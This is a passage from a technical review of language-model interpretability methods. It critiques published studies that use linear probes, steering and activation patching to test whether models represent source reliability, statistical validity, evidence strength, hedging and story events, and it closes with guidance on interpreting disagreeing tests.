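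This makes sense if the tag acts during training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that training on a reliable-tag definition changed the weights in a direction more similar to the change produced by the related questions. Learning the definition would then also improve the answers, and the model would not need to look up the tag later. Allen-Zhu and Li reported a related effect in 2024, in which putting a fixed string at the start of useful training documents helped a model answer questions about them.

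The probes tested a decodability claim only at the time of answering. Nobody probed the tag's activations while the model read a new definition, where one would expect the source's reliability to be represented. A researcher could test causation by swapping the two tags' activations during the second stage of training and checking whether the model then learns more from the unreliable source.

### Unsound methods and impossible statistics

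Pradhan and Goley varied what one source, an analyst, wrote in the thread of four disagreeing sources. The analyst gave a figure either alone, with a suitable method and valid, impossible or no statistics, or with an unsuitable method described in heavy jargon, with or without statistics. They measured the analyst's influence as the fraction of the distance from the other sources' average to the analyst's figure that the model moved. If the analyst says 49%, the others average 82% and the model answers 60%, it has moved 22 of the 33 points, an influence of 0.67. When no other source agreed with the analyst, describing a suitable method with valid statistics raised the influence by 0.45 on average, compared with giving the figure alone. Describing an unsuitable method in jargon had little effect.

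To test decodability, they trained mean-difference probes on the final token of the prompt in two 32-billion-parameter models. They trained each probe in one subject area (venture capital, marketing or public health) and tested it in another. The table gives the average AUROC at layer 8 of 64.

| What the probe had to tell apart | Qwen3 | OLMo 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable and unsuitable methods, with statistics | 0.83 | 0.92 |
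| Suitable and unsuitable methods, without statistics | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Statistics present and absent, suitable method | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Statistics present and absent, unsuitable method | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Valid and impossible statistics, same method | 0.52 | 0.56 |

So in both models the activations carry information about whether a message contains statistics, in a form that transfers between subject areas, but not about whether the statistics are possible. A small nonlinear probe did no better at distinguishing possible statistics from impossible ones.

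The result for methods survives some obvious controls. The descriptions of unsuitable methods were shorter, but removing the direction for length lowered OLMo's AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.79. Removing the direction for jargon density left both models at about 0.9. A bigger concern is that the thousands of prompts use only three pairs of methods, with one suitable and one unsuitable method for each subject area. Any feature that happens to differ in the same direction in all three pairs would transfer just as well, and a feature that differs at random has a one-in-four chance of matching across the pairs in this way. The probe needs testing on dozens of method descriptions before anyone can say that it detects soundness.

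#### Whether the information collapses

Pradhan and Goley also report that models separate valid from impossible statistics when given the analyst's claim alone, but that this separability drops sharply in the four-source thread, from 0.87 to 0.52 in Qwen and from 0.88 to 0.56 in OLMo.

Separability here means the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever is larger. A probe that ranks every pair backwards therefore counts as perfect, and several did rank every pair backwards. Probes trained on public health had an AUROC of 0.00 in both other areas. With the ordinary AUROC, which Pradhan and Goley used for methods, the averages for isolated claims are only about 0.40 and 0.46, so by that measure validity doesn't transfer between subject areas even for isolated claims.

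The drop may also come from how much the prompts vary in each setting. If isolated prompts differ in little except the statistics, almost any direction will separate the two versions, with one or the other scoring higher, and separability will be high whatever the model represents. The four-source threads differ in many other ways, which spreads out the scores and pulls separability towards 0.5. Measuring separability along random directions in both settings would show how much of the drop this explains.

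Some of the information also remains in the thread. A probe trained and tested within venture capital separated impossible intervals from valid ones in OLMo with an AUROC of 0.995, though it may have been detecting unusual digits. There is also some behavioural evidence from Claude Opus 4.5. Without special instructions, valid and impossible statistics influenced the analyst almost equally, at 0.68 and 0.67. When the prompt told the model to check that each source's statistics were consistent, these figures fell to 0.63 and 0.43. Pradhan and Goley call the effect of such prompts blanket scepticism because trust in valid statistics fell too, but in this model it fell much less than trust in impossible ones.

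To test causation, they added noise to the tokens describing the analyst's method and statistics, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. Restoring these tokens in the lower layers recovered much of the original estimate, and the pattern was nearly the same for valid and impossible statistics. The analyst's wording therefore influences the estimate through those token positions. But the experiment didn't change the direction the probes found, so it doesn't test whether the model uses that direction. A more direct test would take a thread with a suitable method and replace only the activation's score along that direction with the score from a thread with an unsuitable method. If the model uses the direction, the analyst's influence should fall.

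### The strength of medical evidence

A sound method can still produce weak evidence, for example if only one small trial has used it. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tests whether 22 open-weight models represent the strength of evidence, using 20,611 medical claims graded high, moderate, low or very low.

Logistic probes on the last token of each claim had a median AUROC of 0.72, better than the shuffled-label control. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and character sequences reached 0.79, and adding a model's activations to it didn't help for any of the 22 models. Probes trained on grades from two of the three grading systems had an AUROC of only 0.52 on the third. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the highest score. These results suggest that the probes mostly detected vocabulary,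 as Tayebi Arasteh concludes.

The paper's other main conclusion is that models can't state the grades that their activations contain. When asked for a grade, the models were right 22% of the time at the median, against 47% for the probes and 25% for random guessing. These figures exaggerate the difference. Almost half of the test claims had the grade "low", so always answering "low" would be right 49% of the time. The probes had learned how common each grade was from 14,425 labelled claims, while the models were given at most eight examples. Rank correlation with the correct grade is a fairer comparison, and the probes still do better, at 0.34 against −0.03 for the stated grades without examples and 0.08 with them.

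The labels also limit how well a model could be expected to grade the claims. About 96% of the graded claims report the findings of a single trial, and their grades come from an automatic score for the trial's risk of bias. A sentence about a trial's result usually contains little information about how well the investigators ran the trial, so a model that grades such sentences at chance may have no information about their reliability to express.

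Tayebi Arasteh also argues that evidence strength is separate from truth, because the directions for the two were orthogonal in a set of claims where their labels were uncorrelated. But the high-grade claims in that set were official recommendations and overturned medical practices, while the low-grade ones came from a collection of trial findings written to a template. The probe for grade reached 99.9%, almost certainly by detecting which collection a claim came from. The orthogonality may therefore reflect how writing style relates to truth more than how evidence strength does.

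This study included a causal test, and the result was negative. Steering along the direction for grade changed stated certainty more than steering along random directions in only three of six models. The direction came from a ridge probe, and Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that a mean-difference direction would have been a fairer test. A better experiment would use pairs of claims that differ only in the evidence behind them, such as "one trial with 40 patients" and "twelve trials with 20,000 patients". It could then measure how firmly the model recommends the treatment.

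### Hedged wording

A probe can trivially decode hedging from any activation that preserves the word "may". A useful probe would have to work on hedging phrases absent from its training data.

Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, measured the distance between activations for certain and hedged statements in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The distance grew from layer to layer, and they conclude that deeper layers increasingly encode uncertainty, but their procedure can't establish this. Each prompt contained a sentence with a blank and two options, such as "A) Must B) Might", and ended with the letter of one option, where they compared the activations. Different letters produce different activations even without any hedging, and activations tend to get longer in later layers, which increases any distance between them. The sentences also came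 from a general collection of persuasive claims, on topics such as online privacy, rather than from clinical texts. The study tests neither kind of claim, because it includes no intervention and no probe tested on unseen texts.

Behavioural evidence suggests that models handle hedging badly. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) reports that they change the certainty of clinical text even when prompted to preserve it. Either their activations don't distinguish "possible" from "probable", or they do and the difference doesn't affect the output.

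An experiment to decide between these explanations needs graded labels. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2026) provides a good starting point, an expert-validated ranking of common hedging phrases that assigns each finding a probability. A tester could insert these phrases into otherwise identical reports, train a ridge probe on half of the phrases and test it on the other half. If the probe succeeds, the tester could patch activations from a report of "possible pneumonia" into one of "probable pneumonia". The model's summary should then become more tentative but still name pneumonia.

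## Interpreting results when the tests disagree

Suppose a probe could tell "possible pneumonia" from "probable pneumonia", but patching the activations left the model's summary unchanged. The model might still use the difference, because later layers could also get this information from another direction or token, or the patch might have been too small to change the summary.

A probe and an intervention together have four possible outcomes, and each has several possible explanations. In the table, "effect" means only that the intervention changed the model's output.

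| Outcome | Remaining explanation | Next experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decodable, effect | The model uses the information | Exchange the direction's score between ordinary inputs and check that the output changes as predicted |
| Decodable, effect | The intervention works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use | Replace the whole activation at the same place and see whether the effect remains |
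| Decodable, effect | The direction carries a correlated property | Repeat both tests on inputs where the two properties disagree |
| Decodable, no effect | The model doesn't use the information | Erase it from every layer and check that new probes fail |
| Decodable, no effect | The activations carry a second copy | Train a new probe on the altered activations |
| Decodable, no effect | The intervention was too weak or in the wrong place | Use the same method on a property known to affect the output |
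| Not decodable, effect | The information has a nonlinear form | Compare nonlinear probes on the trained model and on an untrained copy |
| Not decodable, effect | The probe used the wrong token or layer | Train probes at the other positions |
| Not decodable, effect | The intervention disturbs the model generally | Compare it with random directions that have the same side effect, and test opposite cases |
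| Neither | The information is absent there | Test other layers, tokens and kinds of probe |
| Neither | The tests were too insensitive | Collect more data and test a property known to be present |

### Decodable without effect: the second copy

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a puzzle solver with 27 million parameters, which isn't a language model but raises the same problem. The network repeatedly updates two internal states, one of them called the high-level state. Linear probes on that state were about 88% accurate at detecting whether a Sudoku cell broke a row, column or box rule. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how many cells break a rule, since always answering "no" might also do well. Yet removing the probes' directions changed the solutions about as little as removing random directions. Setting the whole high-level state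 to zero at every step lowered cell accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the probes' directions have no special causal role and that the network spreads its computation across the state. They also found that removing the 50 most active sparse autoencoder features had no more effect than removing 50 random ones. They are right about the directions, but the network may still use information about rule violations, because removing a probe's direction may not remove that information.

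*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. If the activation is $h = (y, y)$ and the probe uses the first component, projecting that component out leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ from the second component.

A near-zero effect from removing one direction is not evidence that a model doesn't use the information. Jiang tested small networks trained on tasks such as parity, where the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd. These networks must use the information, because it is the answer they have to give. In one network, a probe on the last layer was 98.7% accurate, and after Jiang removed that probe's direction, a newly trained probe was 98.8% accurate. Across the networks trained on parity and on a task about combining permutations, removing one direction eliminated at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance.

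Jiang then used INLP to remove many directions. This reduced accuracy above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. Jiang takes this as evidence that the networks depend on the information, but nearly all these erasures were at the last layer, where a large drop is close to guaranteed. If no linear probe can recover the answer there, the network's own output step, which is close to linear, will usually fail too.

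A result from an early layer is more informative. In a transformer trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, using INLP to remove 32 of 128 directions from the first layer reduced above-chance accuracy by 83%, compared with 4% for random directions. Some of that loss may still come from other information that INLP removed.

In one training run on parity, INLP reduced a new probe to 51.4% accuracy, about the same as guessing, yet the network solved the task as well as before. The answer has to pass through the layer where INLP was applied, so the network must still have been using it there in a form the linear probes couldn't read.

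Language models can encode the same property more than once, too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed up to ten directions that identify which language a text is in. In three models, the accuracy of the existing probes fell to between 24% and 36%, while retrained probes stayed near their maximum accuracy. If a study erases a property and concludes that the model doesn't use it, that conclusion shouldn't be accepted unless a new probe was trained after the erasure, which takes little work.

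### Interventions too weak or in the wrong place

Steering can also give a null result because the push is too small. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but pushes along the probe's direction, at most 8.6% of the typical activation's length, had no consistent effect. The model answered none of the test questions truthfully before steering, so the experiment could detect only an increase in truthful answers, and the pushes may have been too small to change any answers.

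The effect of steering also depends on which tokens it is applied to. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested a direction meant to make a model act on its own instead of asking the user. Adding the direction while the model processed the prompt worked, but adding it only during generation had no significant effect. Martorell and Bianchi found nearly the reverse for a model's ratings of its own state, so no single choice of tokens suits every property.

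A third possibility is that the direction is wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for a direction separating text from images in Chameleon-30B, a model trained on both, to test whether the model uses it for spatial reasoning about text. They first estimated the direction from the model's token vectors and from artificial token sequences. Removing those directions had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. When they re-estimated the direction from real images, removing it lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 33 percentage points more than on a logic task.

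A probe and an intervention meant to use the same activation can use different vectors without anyone noticing. Jiang notes that for one family of models, standard software returns the last layer's vector after a normalization step, while interventions usually change it before that step.

### What a probe's weights reveal about the model

Another experiment seems to show that information can be decodable without affecting the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. A probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, each with its own direction. They ranked the features once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's,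 and once by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the gap between the logits for "True" and "False".

The two rankings overlapped only weakly. They shared 22 of their top 200 features (11%), more than the 2.4 expected by chance, and their rank correlation was 0.10. Tiwari and colleagues then removed features and counted how many answers flipped.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
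| --- | --- | --- |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% | Not reported |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the strongest predicted effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

In a related comparison, removing 54 features high in both rankings flipped 27% of answers. Features high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%.

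The probe's direction does affect the answers, despite the paper's title. Removing the whole direction flipped more answers than removing any of the sets of 16 features. Guessing which features matter from the probe's weights alone failed because those weights don't reflect how active a feature is. A feature with a weight of 0.9 adds nothing to the probe's score if it is inactive, while one with a weight of 0.2 and an activity of 10 adds 2. Of the sets, the one chosen by taking activity into account changed both the probe's score and the model's answers the most.

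The experiment leaves open what the direction represents. In one run, removing shared features flipped 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues expected this because they think these features carry evidence that a statement is true, but removing them might just make the model favour the word "False". Asking whether each statement is false would distinguish these explanations, because weaker evidence for truth should then produce more answers of "True". The random features are also a weak control, since removing them hardly changed the model's output probabilities.

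### When a probe beats the model's answer

A probe can also recover the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assigned one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, from a set of about 50, with 256 tokens of filler after each, and asked for KEY1's word. On trials where the model chose a wrong word from the set, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct one with an accuracy of 0.739, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.390. In a harder task, where one key received several words and the model had to give the first, the probe's accuracies were 0.354 and 0.124.

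Karim and colleagues conclude that the answer is "encoded but not used". The claim that it is encoded is well supported, but the claim that it is not used rests on comparing the probe with the word the model chose, and that word reveals very little about the model's scores.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show why with a model that chooses between two options, A and B. Each is correct half the time, and the final activation identifies the correct one perfectly. The model gives these scores:

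| Correct option | Score for A | Score for B | Probability of B | Model's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | −2 | 12% | A |
| B | 0 | −1 | 27% | A |

The model always chooses A, so it is wrong whenever B is correct. A probe on the final activation gives the correct answer in all of those cases. The information also reaches the output scores, although the model's choices don't reflect it. Choosing B whenever its score is above −1.5, and A otherwise, always gives the correct answer.

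Write $Z$ for the correct option, $h$ for the final activation, $s$ for the scores and $\hat{z}$ for the model's choice. The model computes the scores from the activation and the choice from the scores. Neither step can add information about $Z$, so the remaining uncertainty can only stay the same or grow:

$$H(Z \mid h) \le H(Z \mid s) \le H(Z \mid \hat{z}) .$$

In the example, these values are 0, 0 and 1 bit. All the information was lost in the last step, when the model picked the top score. Karim and colleagues prove that if a probe's prediction carries more information than the model's choice, the choice doesn't reflect some of the available information. Their proof doesn't show whether that information was lost before or after the scores. Villuri and colleagues' model, which answered YES to everything while its logits ranked the conclusions well, is a real example of loss after the scores.

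A tester can separate the two by training one decoder on the final activations and another on the scores, then comparing them on the same new trials. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for 193 errors by Pythia-1.4B on a similar task with six pairs in the prompt. The decoder for activations was right 14.0% of the time and the decoder for scores 18.1%. The difference in their losses was close to zero, and its interval included zero. But guessing among the six words in the prompt would be right 16.7% of the time, so neither decoder learned enough for the comparison to be very informative.

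In another, more useful experiment, they had six models track the value of a variable through a Python program. When the models made errors, probes recovered the correct value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing would, but the probes never beat the models' own scores. So a probe can succeed on a model's errors even when the model's scores are just as informative.

Karim and colleagues also repeated the correct pair every 128 tokens. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, this raised correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model can answer when the word is nearby, but the repetition supplies the answer again, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the information the probe found in the original prompts.

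*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) makes the right kind of comparison for judging claims in different languages. It compares a probe's AUROC with that of the model's own scores, and the gap was larger outside English. An earlier version attributed the gap to a nearly right angle between the truth direction and the direction the output step uses, but the angle was about the same in English, so it doesn't explain why the gap was larger in other languages.

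### An effect without decodability

An intervention can have an effect even when no linear probe succeeds. Suppose an activation for the Harwick passages has two components, one for the verb (1 for "upheld", −1 for "rejected") and one for the number (1 for 46, −1 for 4). The Ledger is reliable when their product is 1. No weighted sum of the two components separates the reliable cases, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, from the unreliable ones. A later feed-forward network can compute the product, so replacing $(1, 1)$ with $(-1, 1)$ should lower the model's reliance on the Ledger. The model computes reliability from this activation, but reliability isn't linearly decodable until a later layer.

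Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for cases where steering works but decoding fails, using 12 simple tasks and six models. For each task, the steering direction was the average activation after 15 worked examples minus the average without examples. To test decoding, Nadaf used the logit lens rather than a trained linear probe. The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to activations from earlier layers. The correct answer counted as decodable if it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of inputs at some layer. Steering counted as successful if it produced the correct answer more than 10% of the time.

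Both tests succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations. Decoding alone succeeded in three, steering alone in ten, and neither in one. When asked for capital cities, Llama-3.1-8B reached 88% accuracy with steering, while the logit lens found the right city for only 5.6% of countries.

These ten cases are weaker evidence than they seem because the two tests concern different properties. The direction determines which task the model performs, while the logit lens tests for the answer to a particular question, so a direction for "name the capital" needn't contain "Paris".

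Nadaf then trained a nonlinear probe, which recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, and concluded that the model encodes those answers nonlinearly. A trained linear probe might have recovered them too, along directions the model's final step doesn't use. Three of the other five cases involved naming an object's colour. There are so few colours that a control probe trained on shuffled labels had the right one in its top ten at least 88% of the time, leaving almost no room for a real probe to do better.

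Probing the wrong token position can produce the same pattern. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested activations from the later questions rather than from the definitions, which may be why their probes usually failed to identify a source that had affected learning. A general disturbance is the least interesting explanation and often the easiest to rule out, by testing opposite cases.

### Story events in two models

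Jung, Kim and colleagues (*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, October 2026) tested separately whether they could decode and steer a property of text that a model had not yet written. Four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories. Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's inner state, the relations between characters, or the story's world.

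At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of later events. For the next event, average precision, which rewards ranking events with a label above those without it, was 0.70 in OLMo and 0.75 in Gemma, compared with about 0.47 for always predicting the base rate. In all four models, the probes beat the base rate for at least four events ahead. But only their next-event predictions beat both of the main text-only predictors, which used numerical summaries of the story so far. Predictions further ahead may therefore reflect what the story already makes likely.

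Jung and colleagues steered the models with the probe direction for social events, which change relations between characters. They either added or subtracted this direction, starting at the end of the prompt and continuing until the end of the story. In OLMo, at a strength of 16 standard deviations of the probe's score, adding the direction raised the share of social events by 17.1 percentage points and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4. At twice that strength, adding it raised the share by 26.1 points and subtracting it lowered the share by 32.7, but 7 of the 100 stories steered towards social events contained no events. In Gemma, adding and subtracting the direction both reduced the share of social events at high strengths, and much of the text became degenerate.

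The opposite changes in OLMo are good evidence that the direction influences which events the model writes. A general disturbance can't easily explain them, although the one random direction tested also lowered the share of social events. But 16 standard deviations is far outside the normal range, and the push also changed how often the other kinds of event occurred. So the result doesn't establish that OLMo normally uses this direction to choose the next event. A closer test would take two ordinary stories, swap their scores on the direction at the end of one event, and examine only the next event.

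Gemma's result doesn't show that the model doesn't use the representation, either. The direction came from a logistic probe, and a direction found this way can steer poorly even when it predicts well. Gemma's text also broke down at high steering strengths, which makes any specific effect hard to detect. The pilot had only 30 stories per condition and tested one steering method. A sensible next step would be to steer with a mean-difference direction at several layers.

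An effect opposite to the one predicted counts against a claim, even if it is large. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested whether a decodable direction caused a small model to do worse than chance. If it did, removing the direction should have helped, but the model got steadily worse as the researchers removed more of it. The direction affected the model's performance, but it was not the reason the model did worse than chance.

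### Judging a published claim

These questions catch most of the problems:

1. What else in the texts predicts the labels, and did the researchers test the probe on texts where that cue fails?
2. Does the probe beat a simple text classifier and a decoder trained on the model's own output scores?
3. Do the probe and the intervention concern the same property, layer and token?
4. After an erasure, does a newly trained probe fail?
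5. Does the output change as predicted on opposite cases, and by more than it does for random directions with the same side effect?
6. Is the change no larger than the differences between ordinary inputs?
7. If there was no effect, how large an effect could the experiment have detected?

A direction that passes both tests may not be the model's only representation of a property. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a direction reliably changed the language in which models wrote, but removing it didn't completely erase language identity. This evidence supports the paper's description of the direction as a useful part of a broader representation, but not a stronger claim.

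If a study of source reliability handles these questions well, the strongest sentence it can support depends on the outcome:

| Outcome | Strongest sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Decodable, predicted effect from exchanging scores between ordinary inputs | "On these inputs, the model uses information about source reliability that is linearly decodable at this layer and token." |
| Decodable, predicted effect from steering only | "Reliability is linearly decodable here, and pushing activations along this direction changes how much weight the model gives the source." |
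| Decodable, no effect | "Reliability is linearly decodable here, but this intervention changed the source's weight by less than the stated amount." |
| Not decodable, effect | "Changing these activations changes the source's weight, but the linear probes tested could not predict reliability from them." |
| Neither | "We found no linearly decodable information about reliability here and no effect above the stated size." |
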